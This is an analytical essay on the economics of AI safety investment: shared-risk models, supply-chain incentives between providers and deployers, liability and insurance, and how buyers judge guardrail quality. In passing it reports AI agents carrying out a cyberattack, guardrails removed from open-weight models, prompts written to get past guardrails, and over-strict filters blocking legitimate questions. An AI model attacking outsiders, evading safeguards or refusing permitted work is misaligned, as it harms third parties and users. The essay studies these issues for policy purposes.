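The incentive to invest can almost disappear in large groups. On a computer network, one infected machine can infect all the others. With q still at 0.25 and ten unprotected neighbours, a firm has only about a 6% chance of escaping infection from them, so protection is worth about 11 to it. A bomb can destroy only one plane, so protection is still worth about 155 to an airline when ten others are unprotected.

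### Does harm from AI spread in this way?

One firm's safety often doesn't depend on what other firms do. If the homework chatbot gives a pupil dangerous advice about eating, a rival's poor filter did not make that more likely, and the advice does not make the rival's product less safe, so q is zero in the model. The company may still spend too little on protection because the pupil bears most of the harm, but subsidising its rivals would not change what protection is worth to it, so tipping cannot occur.

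The assumption that a loss can happen only once also fits some AI firms better than others. It fits a five-person company that one lawsuit could close, because a second lawsuit would add no further loss. It doesn't fit a large provider that pays compensation for each of many small failures. If losses add up, protection in the example saves 200 whether or not the other firm invests, and the coordination problem disappears.

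The comparison would be stronger for AI systems that are directly linked to one another than for a chatbot that only answers its own users. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) analyses an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents carried out a cyberattack on an organisation that had no part in the experiment they came from. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses Kunreuther and Heal's idea to argue that financial firms acting separately will protect their AI agents too little. In both settings, harm can spread from one organisation to another.

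One firm's accident can harm other firms through public opinion, even when their systems never interact. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares a possible AI disaster to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and warns that the public could lose trust in the whole industry. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a more extreme version, in which a disaster permanently ends the profits of both competing AI firms. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, shared exposure can make firms less careful. If schools would drop all homework chatbots after a scandal at any one company, a careful company has less to gain from its own precautions, because it could still lose its contracts.

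### Matching AI safety tools to the three cases

Many AI safety tools fit one case when somebody makes them and another when firms use them.

| Tool | Making or supplying it | Using it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared classifier | Best shot: a good one makes most others unnecessary | Weakest link, if abusers can move to a service without it |
| Test suite | Best shot for the code, total effort for the test questions | Mainly protects the firm's own users |
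| Review console | Best shot: everyone can copy the best code | Mainly protects the firm's own users |
| Hash list | Total effort: each new item adds to the list | Weakest link, if uploaders can find a site that doesn't check |
| Pooled incident reports | Total effort: each report can reveal something new | Mainly protects the firms that act on them |

If one organisation trains a good classifier for messages about self-harm and releases it, a tenth-best classifier adds very little. For tools like this, a funder should pay for one very good version instead of many competing ones. Each tool still has to be judged on a particular job, since a filter that works on English homework questions may miss the same problem in Welsh. Keeping a second tool also has some value, because firms that all use the same one share its mistakes.

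A mediocre free tool can reduce safety in the best-shot case. In the example with $90,000 and $160,000 at stake, suppose a funder releases a tool worth $20,000 of effort before either firm has built anything. The larger firm now has too little to gain from building its own $30,000 version, so the chance of failure is 33% instead of 25%. The funder could avoid this by building the $40,000 version. No funder is needed when someone gains enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. Blomquist and colleagues call such actors a "privileged group". They apply the term to states, but a large provider that needs a classifier for its own products is in much the same position.

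The weakest-link model better describes abuse that moves between services. A bully who wants forty cruel messages needs only one chatbot that will write them, so improving the strictest chatbot doesn't help the victim. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign went ahead without its help. The user's wider operations involved locally run models, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted that the company was increasingly finding people who seemed to use several AI models for the same scheme.

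The obvious remedy is to give free tools to the firms with the weakest defences. In the weakest-link example, paying 28% of the smaller firm's costs would raise its spending to about $25,000, and the larger firm would match it without any subsidy. Giving the same money to the larger firm would achieve nothing. Both firms in Varian's model suffer when the defence fails, but a company whose chatbot turns the bully away loses nothing if the bully then succeeds elsewhere, so it has little reason to help a firm with weaker defences.

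A firm may even spend too much on safety if its defences divert attackers to other firms. A burglar alarm likewise protects its owner partly by sending the burglar next door, at the neighbour's expense. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) cites work showing that when attackers choose their targets, this effect can reverse the usual finding that firms underinvest. Heal and Kunreuther point out that displaced attacks also give the remaining unprotected firms more reason to invest. With AI abuse, this pressure depends on the unprotected firm losing something when abusers arrive, and a company that never hears from the victims may notice only that it has more users.

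Some laggards will also not adopt any free tool. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that removing the guardrails from open-weight models used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become much easier. Someone who has removed them on purpose will not install a replacement, so free guardrails on every commercial chatbot may do little to stop a determined abuser. They are more useful against a pupil acting on impulse, who may give up after one refusal. Each service that adds a filter prevents some harm of this kind, so impulsive abuse is closer to a total-effort problem than a weakest-link one.

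Incident reports are the clearest case of total effort. If the homework company discovers a new way of tricking its chatbot, its report can help every other deployer. Moore notes that any firm with a team watching for attacks routinely collects such information, but most of the benefit of sharing it goes to others. A funder might investigate incidents and publish the results free. In the example, however, the larger firm only wants total effort to reach $30,000, so if the funder supplies $20,000, the firm cuts its own spending to $10,000 and nobody is safer.

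Rewarding contributors works better. If the funder instead paid 36 cents of every dollar the larger firm spent, the firm would choose to spend $40,000, the best amount for the two firms combined, and the funder would pay $14,400. The example exaggerates how easily one contributor can replace another, since a firm can report only the incidents it sees. The pool therefore needs reports from small developers as well as from one large provider. At a five-person company, writing a report takes time away from the product, so a reward for reporting would have to cover that time.

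## Does the AI supply chain correct the shortfall or deepen it?

The homework company pays its provider for the model behind the chatbot, so they could in principle agree on who makes the model safer and who pays for it. When a provider makes its model safer, every deployer using it benefits, including those that would have done nothing themselves. Whether the provider has enough reason to do this depends on how much of the benefit it earns back in fees.

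### How safety spending moves along the chain

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that rents its model to several competing deployers. Events happen in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much to invest in making the model safer.
2. Each deployer bargains with the provider over an access fee, the price of using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety work of its own to add.
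4. The deployers compete for customers by deciding how much to produce.

Everyone looks ahead, so the provider chooses its investment knowing how the deployers will respond. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies can train the chatbot further on their own data or pay the provider to do more safety training.

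Tsoy counts safety investment in training examples. If the provider collects n examples and a deployer adds k, the deployer's total is

k + n^ρ

where ρ is between 0 and 1, because the provider's general examples help less with a particular job than the deployer's own. For each unit the deployer sells, accidents cost it b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where b sets the size of the cost and β sets how quickly more examples reduce it. Each example helps less than the one before. The same reasoning applies to filters and tests, as long as the provider's tools and the deployer's tools prevent the same accidents.

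In this model, only deployers lose reputation or face penalties when accidents happen. That is close to commercial practice. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, AI vendors cap their liability, which pushes the remaining risk down to deployers and then to consumers. Tsoy considers accidents such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, but not catastrophes. He also assumes that deployers have identical costs, that AI is useful but doesn't let any deployer drive the others out of business, and that deployers know how much safety work the provider has done before they decide how much to do themselves.

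A deployer then follows the same rule as Gordon and Loeb's firm, and adds examples until the last one costs as much as it saves. If λ is the cost of an example and A is how strongly the deployer's profit responds to its costs, this happens at a total of

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

The provider's work counts towards that total, so the deployer adds only what is missing:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Suppose k_m is 100 and ρ is 0.5, so that the provider's contribution is the square root of its investment.

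| Provider's investment (n) | Provider's contribution (n^0.5) | Each deployer adds | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the model before extra safety training) | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| 625 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 40,000 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

If the provider invests 10,000, the deployers save money, but a pupil using the chatbot is no safer than if the provider had done no extra work. Total safety rises only when the provider invests more than 10,000.

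### Why deployers may overspend while the provider underspends

Tsoy finds that competing deployers generally invest more than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A safer chatbot has lower accident costs, so its owner can sell more and take customers from rivals. Those customers add to the owner's sales but not to the industry's, since they only move from one firm to another. With ten deployers whose products are partial substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, the deployers invest a total of 100, while 50 would maximise their combined profit.

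Competition pushes the deployers to spend more than would maximize their combined profit, but they can still spend too little from the public's point of view. Combined profit leaves out the harm accidents do to other people, and in an appendix Tsoy shows how to add harm to consumers. If every dollar that accidents cost a deployer comes with $3 of harm to others, and safety training can reduce both equally well, the best total for society in the same example is about 184, far more than the deployers spend.

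More competition does not always help either, because it also reduces each deployer's sales and profits, leaving each with less to gain from cutting its accident costs. In Tsoy's model, k_m falls as the number of deployers grows.

The provider underinvests for a different reason, because it spends the money before it negotiates fees with deployers. Suppose 100 deployers use its model, each tops up to 100, and an example costs anyone $1. If the provider raised its investment from 625 to 2,500, it would spend another $1,875 and save each deployer $25, or $2,500 in total. The combined profit of the provider and deployers would rise by $625. But if the provider has as much bargaining power as each deployer, it recovers only half of the savings, or $1,250. That is less than the extra $1,875, so it stops at 625.

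The deployers would gain by jointly paying the provider to invest more in safety, but each bargains separately, and a safer model would also benefit deployers that had not paid for it. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. The provider invests more if it charges a flat subscription than if it charges per token (a small piece of text, the usual unit for billing AI use). Per-token fees raise the deployer's cost of serving each customer, so each dollar of fees reduces the deployer's profit by more than a dollar.

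A provider with enough customers would go further. With k_m held at 100, it would invest 10,000 once it had 400 deployers, and the deployers would then add nothing. With 800 deployers and β equal to 1, it would invest about 15,900 and raise the total to 126. Widely used models can therefore be safer than their deployers would have made them, even though the provider captures only half the benefit.

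Bargaining is probably the model's least realistic assumption for small developers. A five-person company pays the published price and has no say in how the provider spends the money. The model fits large deployers better because they can threaten to switch providers. Tsoy argues that rival providers and open-weight models would lower fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety. But a deployer that builds on an open model may get no further safety training from upstream, and would then have to reach k_m itself.

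### What free upstream safety replaces

Crowding out would limit the effect of both free safety tools and the provider's own work. Suppose a nonprofit releases a free filter worth 50 on Tsoy's scale when the provider already contributes 25. A deployer with a k_m of 100 would cut its own contribution from 75 to 25, which saves it $50 and leaves its customers exactly as safe as before. If the provider and deployer then renegotiate, the provider can take half the saving through a higher fee.

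A second deployer bears very little of the harm it causes, so its k_m is only 20. Before the filter, it added nothing because the provider's 25 was already more than it wanted. The same filter raises its total from 25 to 75. A funder who measures success by the number of firms using the filter would count both deployers equally, although only the second became safer.

The careless deployer has little reason to install the filter, but it would get safety training built into the model without doing any work. That is a reason to fund safety upstream even if careful deployers respond by cutting their own safety budgets. But a provider that cannot tell a chemistry lesson from a threat may refuse both.

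How much of a deployer's own safety work a free tool displaces depends on how the two combine. Tsoy's model adds them together, so the deployer can substitute one for the other and still reach its target. In the earlier example based on Gordon and Loeb's model, a free tool halved the risk at every level of spending, and the firm cut its own budget by more than half but still ended up safer. Displacement would be smaller still for a tool that prevents a harm the deployer was ignoring, because the deployer had no spending on that harm to cut.

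### When a weak rule makes products less safe

In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for the total never reduces safety. A minimum of 80 changes nothing, because the deployers already reach 100, and a minimum of 120 raises the total to 120. A very strict minimum could lead deployers to stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), however, conclude in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak minimum imposed only on deployers can make products less safe than no rule at all.

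In the model, one provider and one deployer agree how to split their revenue before either invests in safety. In the worked example, revenue equals the product's final level of safety. The provider's cost is the square of the safety it builds, and the deployer's cost is the square of what it adds. With an equal split and no regulation, each contributes 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.50. The provider receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, leaving a profit of 0.1875.

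Suppose a regulator requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of 0.49. If the provider does nothing, the deployer has to supply all 0.49. The provider's revenue falls slightly, from 0.25 to 0.245, but it no longer has any costs, so its profit rises to 0.245. The deployer is left with a profit of about 0.005, just enough to stay in business. Laufer and colleagues also let the two parties agree on their split after learning of the rule. This changes how they divide the work and the revenue, but safety still ends up at 0.49.

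A weaker rule can do more damage than this fall of 0.01. If the split stays equal, a minimum of 0.38 is enough to make the provider withdraw, and safety drops from 0.50 to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this type in which the two parties share the revenue has some weak minimum that backfires. They also solved 49,686 versions in which products differ in performance as well as safety, and some minimums backfired there too.

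The two papers reach different conclusions because their models differ in how a deployer reacts when the provider does less. In Tsoy's model, the deployer makes up the difference because each extra unit of safety is worth more to it when it has less. Total safety therefore never falls below k_m, however little the provider does. In the example from Laufer and colleagues, each unit of safety brings in the same revenue, so the deployer adds 0.25 however much the provider has built. Without the rule, safety would fall to 0.25 if the provider withdrew, and the provider would lose money. The rule makes withdrawing profitable because it forces the deployer to replace most of the missing work.

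It also matters when the provider's payment is set. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fee after investing, so if it cuts its safety work, it has a smaller gain to bargain over. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the provider's share is fixed before it invests, and the deployer bears the whole cost of making up any shortfall.

What a free tool achieves depends on the same assumption about how the deployer reacts. If the deployer adds 0.25 regardless, a free filter worth 0.2 raises the product's safety by the full 0.2. If the deployer tops up to a target, the filter may add nothing. For any one kind of accident, Tsoy's version is more plausible in the long run, because a deployer gains less from further precautions as accidents become rarer. But a small company that applies the same filter to whichever model it rents behaves more like the deployer in Laufer and colleagues' example.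 Neither paper tests its assumption on real firms.

Laufer and colleagues propose regulating both parties. In their example, requiring a safety level of 0.5 from the provider and 1 from the finished product doubles safety and raises each party's profit from 0.1875 to 0.25. Each party would invest more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and regulating both provides that assurance. A rule that requires only deployers to install a particular tool doesn't assure them that the provider will also invest.

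### Harm that nobody traces and races to release

In both models, firms have a commercial reason to care about safety. Tsoy's deployers pay when accidents happen, and Laufer and colleagues' firms earn more from a safer product. Bengio and colleagues argue that private firms have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, arrives late, or is hard to trace to its source. For example, a pupil who follows the homework chatbot's advice about eating may become ill months later, when nobody connects her illness with the chatbot.

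In Tsoy's formula, if β is 1 and the deployer pays for only one accident in four, b falls to a quarter of its former value and k_m falls from 100 to 50. Courts may not close the gap. Bengio and colleagues note that harm is difficult to trace to a particular design choice, and that model developers, application builders, deployers and users all share responsibility.

They also warn that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. Neither Tsoy nor Laufer and colleagues include this cost, and free tools do little to reduce it. Suppose schools choose their homework chatbots in August, and two weeks of testing would make a company miss $30,000 in contracts. A free test suite would save the company the price of the software, but it would still lose the $30,000.

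The pressure is stronger among the firms building the most capable models. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, quotes Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who said he dragged his feet on AI until he concluded that "it's happening whether I do it or not". *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides experimental support, reporting that people playing a simplified AI race responded to their opponent's last move and were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. A game played by volunteers is weak evidence about how companies behave, but the result suggests that the firms most tempted to skip safety work may be those trying to catch up.

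Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares spending on safety with slowing down. In his model, three labs compete to reach an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going faster improves a lab's chance of winning the market, but all three share the risk of a catastrophe. At the start, the labs spend 5% of their computing on safety and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the 75% from another group's scenario as an assumption, so only the comparisons are informative. Forcing every lab to spend 25% on safety lowers the chance to 53.6%. A speed rule that applies to all three labs, stretching the critical period from 18 months to 69, lowers it to 4.1%.

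If this is roughly right, cheaper safety tools would help frontier labs but leave most of the danger in place, because each lab would still gain as much from going faster. Gan makes the same criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. He also finds that one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives somewhat more reason for hope. In its model, two evenly matched firms both pause as long as their capabilities are not too far above the safe level, and race once they are well above it.

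Competition can therefore raise or lower spending on safety, depending on who notices the harm. If customers see the accidents and blame the deployer, competition pushes the deployer to prevent them, as in Tsoy's model. If the victims are outsiders, competition mostly rewards speed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* similarly finds that market discipline is much weaker for catastrophes that harm people who never bought the product.

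### Making firms pay for more of the harm

Tsoy finds that if a regulator moves part of the liability for accidents from deployers to the provider, nobody's safety spending changes, because the provider passes the cost back through higher fees. Making the provider liable without reducing deployers' liability raises safety spending when firms can prevent most of the accidents. When they can't, it mainly makes AI less profitable and may reduce safety spending.

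This result depends on everyone being able to pay the damages they owe. The homework company could not pay for a serious injury, so most of its liability would go unpaid. Moving that unpaid part to a provider that can pay it would have the same effect as adding new liability. The case for upstream liability is therefore strongest where deployers are small.

A catastrophe could cause more damage than even a large provider can pay for. Friedman proposes that when one frontier firm causes damage beyond its means, the others should have to cover the rest, in proportion to how risky each is. He borrows the idea from American state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. Suppose five equally risky firms can each pay $20 billion, and one causes $100 billion of damage. That firm would pay $20 billion, and so would each of the other four.

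Such a rule would make giving safety tools away more valuable to a firm. If a firm gives its four rivals a tool that lowers the chance of such a disaster at each of them by 0.1 percentage points, its own expected payments fall by $80 million. Under ordinary liability, making its rivals safer would save it nothing. According to a blog post from the Institute for Law & AI, liability in general addresses risks to third parties but does not by itself solve the public-good problem of safety research. The rule would address that weakness.

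The main objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when others will share the losses. Friedman's simplest answer is that the other firms should pay only after the responsible firm has spent everything it has. That firm then has as much to lose as it does today, and its rivals have a new reason to watch it. But he doubts that bankruptcy is always the best trigger, since a failing firm might be close to an important safety discovery or might sell its technology to somebody less careful. Any earlier trigger would require other controls on moral hazard, such as making the firm repay the money over time.

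The proposal also depends on courts finding firms liable, as Friedman acknowledges. Lawmakers have not moved strongly in that direction. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large companies to report their risks and safeguards but does not focus on liability for harm, unlike a bill vetoed a year earlier. The firms' ability to pay is also limited. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, which is 160 times the combined assets of the five firms in the example.

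Compulsory insurance would reward firms for installing safety tools by lowering their premiums. The small firm in the earlier example would spend at most $50,000 to install a free tool that cut the chance of a $4 million incident from 0.4 to 0.2. If the law required it to insure against the full $4 million, a fair premium would be $1.6 million without the tool and $800,000 with it. The firm would then have a reason to install the tool even if installation cost several hundred thousand dollars. But it could not afford either premium and might have to close. That may be the right outcome for a product that does so much expected harm, but not if the insurer has overestimated the risk.

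The main objection to making insurance compulsory is that insurers may not be able to estimate the risk at all. If nobody would sell the insurance, requiring it would amount to a ban. CSIS reports that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the safety controls that customers describe exist. State regulators in the United States have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from business policies. Specialist policies typically stop at $25 million to $50 million, and OpenAI reportedly has cover of only about $300 million, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a single settlement.

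*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, proposes a narrower insurance requirement. It would apply to a few large developers and cover only catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that the developers jointly own. That insurer could afford to study its members closely and fund safety research. Developers would not be allowed to set up their own individual insurers instead. The paper examines how insurers have dealt with nuclear accidents, terrorism and pandemics for evidence that such risks can be priced. But the requirement would not cover the homework company, so it would give small developers no new reason to install safety tooling.

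To cover ordinary deployers, insurers first need better information. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents, which would show how often accidents happen and what they cost. It also wants governments to license independent organisations that could check a company's safety controls on an insurer's behalf. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS notes that insurers never developed a way to verify what customers told them.

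## Can buyers tell a good safety tool from a poor one?

Insurers have trouble verifying whether a customer's safety controls work, and the customer often doesn't know either. Suppose the homework company wants a guardrail against dangerous advice about eating. Every vendor promises high accuracy, and the five people at the company have no way to check. They can't sensibly pay more for a better product if they don't know which one it is.

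### The market for lemons

George Akerlof used the second-hand car market to describe this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Sellers know whether a car is sound or defective (a "lemon"), but buyers don't, so they offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of sound cars find this too low and keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, and buyers offer even less. Eventually, only lemons may be left. Anderson applied the argument to security products in 2001. Buyers who can't tell strong protection from weak won't pay extra for it, so vendors have little reason to provide it.

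Suppose vendors sell two guardrails that look the same to a buyer, and half of those on sale are good.

| | Good guardrail | Poor guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Losses it prevents for the buyer each year | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Vendor's yearly cost per customer | $7,000 | $1,000 |
| Total gain from a sale | $3,000 | $1,000 |

Buyers will pay up to the average value, $6,000. The good vendor would lose $1,000 on each sale at that price, so it withdraws. Buyers then realise that only poor guardrails remain and pay at most $2,000. Each sale now creates $2,000 less total gain than a sale of the good guardrail would have. The good vendor could stay in the market if at least 62.5% of the guardrails on sale were good, because the average value would then cover its cost. Even then, it could save $6,000 per customer by quietly supplying the poor version.

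Akerlof suggested guarantees, brand names and licensing as remedies when buyers can't judge quality. Guarantees are hard to get for AI safety tools because AI vendors usually cap their liability. Buyers also learn less from using a safety tool than from driving a car. A bad car breaks down in front of its owner, but when a guardrail misses a dangerous answer, a user reads it and the company that bought the guardrail may not notice.

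### Why most alerts can be false

A guardrail can miss a harmful message or wrongly flag a harmless one. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) measured both errors for three open guardrails on 13 public datasets. On average, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 49% of the harmful messages and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones.

Suppose the homework chatbot handles 100,000 messages a month, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. At those error rates, the guardrail catches 51 of the 100 harmful messages and wrongly flags 5,994 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Reviewing all 6,045 alerts at a minute each would take the company about 100 hours a month, and only 51 of them would be real.

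The share of alerts that are real is called precision. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the formula:

precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here p is the share of messages that are harmful, TPR is the share of harmful messages that the guardrail catches, and FPR is the share of harmless messages that it flags. When p is very small, most of the flagged messages are false alarms.

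| Guardrail | Share of messages that are harmful | Real alerts per 100,000 messages | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 51%, wrongly flags 6% | 50% | 25,500 | 3,000 | 89% |
| Catches 51%, wrongly flags 6% | 5% | 2,550 | 5,700 | 31% |
| Catches 51%, wrongly flags 6% | 0.1% | 51 | 5,994 | 0.8% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Many test sets contain about as many harmful items as harmless ones. A vendor testing on such a set could truthfully advertise 89% precision for a product whose alerts would be wrong 99 times out of 100 at the homework company. The last row comes from *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on detecting attempts to deceive people. In that row, more than half of the alerts are false even with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand.

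Overall accuracy is even less informative. A program that never flagged anything would classify about 99.9% of the chatbot's messages correctly, compared with about 94% for the guardrail in the example. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns against relying on accuracy alone for this reason.

The 6% may be too high for ordinary homework questions. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* points out that tests built from deliberately difficult harmless cases can exaggerate false alarms on normal traffic. The company could measure the rate on its own messages, but at 1 in 1,000 someone would have to read about 50,000 of them to find 50 harmful ones. Privacy promises may also forbid staff to read them. Faulkner and colleagues tried using a second model to predict when a guardrail is wrong. The weakest guardrail was right 58% of the time, and the best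 second model correctly judged whether it was right 84% of the time. But the benefit varied sharply between datasets, so a buyer could not count on it.

### Strict and lenient guardrails

A vendor can make almost any guardrail catch more harm by making it stricter, but the guardrail will then also block more legitimate questions. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models and four dedicated guardrails on the same items, about 200 from each of seven public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). One general-purpose model, Llama-3.1-8B, missed only 8% of the harmful items but flagged 85% of the harmless ones. Another, OLMo-2-7B, missed 54% of the harmful items and flagged 10% of the harmless ones.

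The dedicated guardrails all raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but some missed many harmful items. Google's ShieldGemma missed 50% of them and Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 35%. Many of ShieldGemma's misses were in categories it was never supposed to detect, because its policy covers only four types of harm. A buyer who had not read the policy might not know about these gaps.

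Which tool is best depends on how rare harm is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Hu combines them into one cost:

(1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

where π is the share of harmful content and λ is how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. With π at 5% and λ at 1, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest cost of the six general-purpose models, at about 0.12. But having no filter at all would cost only 0.05, because it would miss everything and never raise a false alarm. With λ at 10, no filter costs 0.50, OLMo-2-7B costs 0.36, and the stricter Qwen2.5-32B costs 0.22.

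A firm that bears little of the harm will set λ low, so it may choose a lenient guardrail, or none, even when it fully understands the test results. Better information would fix the lemons problem, but it would not give the firm more reason to protect other people, such as the classmate who receives forty cruel messages.

### Why published scores disagree

Attackers change their methods after a vendor has tested its product, and public test questions can end up in the next guardrail's training data. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guardrails on 1,445 prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study.

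Every guardrail for which Young reports this comparison scored worse on the new prompts than on the public ones, but the two sets are not directly comparable because only 10 of the new prompts were harmless, compared with roughly 500 of the 1,300 public ones. A guardrail that lets almost everything through would therefore score worse on the new set even if it were equally good at spotting harm. This difference in mix explains most of the 26-point drop for Llama Guard 3 8B, which by the study's figures caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and about 19% of the harmful new ones. It does not explain the drop for Qwen3Guard, because the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from about 91% to about 30%.

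Young suspects that Qwen3Guard had seen the public prompts in training, but acknowledges that the data can't prove it. The new prompts may instead have been harder, since Young wrote them to get past guardrails. Either way, the homework company can learn little from a high score on a public benchmark about how a guardrail will handle an attempt that its developers have not seen.

A guardrail can even look too lenient in one comparison and too strict in another. In Young's test, ShieldGemma-9B was far too lenient, allowing 96% of harmless prompts but catching only 32% of harmful ones. *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 guardrails, reports that the ShieldGemma models block safe content much more often than they miss unsafe content. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 85% in Young's test but averaged 68% across the datasets that Faulkner and colleagues used. Changing only the instructions that accompanied each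 prompt moved ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy from 49% to 69%.

Larger guardrail models are not reliably better either. In Young's comparison, the small versions of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 beat the larger ones. Two other guardrails produced the harmful content they were supposed to judge, in 11% and 14% of their responses.

The homework company could try to settle the matter by running a published benchmark itself. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether that is practical. It collected 31 safety benchmarks published between November 2022 and November 2024, covering attacks on language models and the models' tendency to make things up. Two researchers independently tried to run the code on a powerful server, allowing up to four hours of setup and repairs, and the study counted the better result. The work took more than 220 hours. Only 39% of the repositories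 ran without modification, and 16% had flawless installation guides.

Chu and colleagues found no significant improvement over the two years. Researchers cited a benchmark more often when its authors were prominent and when its code ran immediately, but not when the code scored better on standard measures of quality. A benchmark's popularity is therefore some indication of whether it will run, but not of whether it is well made. Broken code also makes scores harder to compare, because two teams that repair it differently may get different results from the same guardrail.

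### Tools that detect child abuse images

Buyers have the least information about classifiers designed to detect new child abuse images, which hash lists cannot catch. Possessing the images is a crime in most countries, so a buyer can't assemble a test set. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) counts fewer than five such classifiers on the market. Some vendors train on confirmed abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which can miss abuse where the child's face is not visible. A buyer usually can't find out which method a product uses.

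François and colleagues say that organisations routinely give up on child safety tools because they can't evaluate them. They offer this as experience rather than a measurement, but it is what we would expect from Akerlof's argument. They also explain that vendors don't publish their error rates because the first to do so looks bad next to rivals that publish nothing.

OpenAI took that risk on 16 November 2026, when it released a free classifier for vetted organisations with a model card, a document describing how the classifier works and where it fails. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught about 61% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children and 85% to 90% of those tagged with other racial groups. No rival publishes such figures, so a buyer can't tell whether switching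 would help. Similar differences in accuracy may well be common. Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind* cites earlier research that found existing tools often do worse for victims from underrepresented backgrounds.

The other published results show how hard it is to base a buying decision on a vendor's figures. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new classifier flags 48% fewer images than the old one while finding about as much abuse. Each flag is therefore nearly twice as likely to be right, but that could mean precision rose from 1% to 2% or from 45% to 87%. At one early partner, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At another, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The partners measured different things, so a third company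 can't use either figure to predict its own results.

ROOST announced a study of how accurate these tools are on 10 November 2026. Rebecca Portnoff leads the research, which will look for gaps in performance and produce a practical guide to evaluating the tools, but it has only just begun and cannot yet help buyers choose. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) connects the study to OpenAI's call for shared, independent testing. ROOST describes the research as independent, but OpenAI helped found ROOST, and Coop connects to OpenAI's and Google's classifiers. Publishing the method and every product's results would help readers judge whether those ties matter.

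To run such tests, François and colleagues suggest that a trusted body, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, keep a secure set of verified images. Developers would submit their models and receive scores in a standard format, without seeing the images. This would also keep the test out of the training data, so the same arrangement could be useful for testing ordinary guardrails.

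### Do labels help?

A label that reliably marked good products could spare the homework company all this work. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman checked one label, the TRUSTe privacy seal, against independent ratings of whether websites sent spam or offered harmful downloads. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

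TRUSTe charged sites for the seal and set requirements that bad sites could meet. Well-known, honest sites had little need for it, while dubious sites gained a lot from looking respectable. A stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau did not have this problem, so a voluntary label can work if bad products fail the test. In 2001, Anderson noted a related weakness in security certification. When vendors choose and pay the laboratory that evaluates them, they look for the most lenient one.

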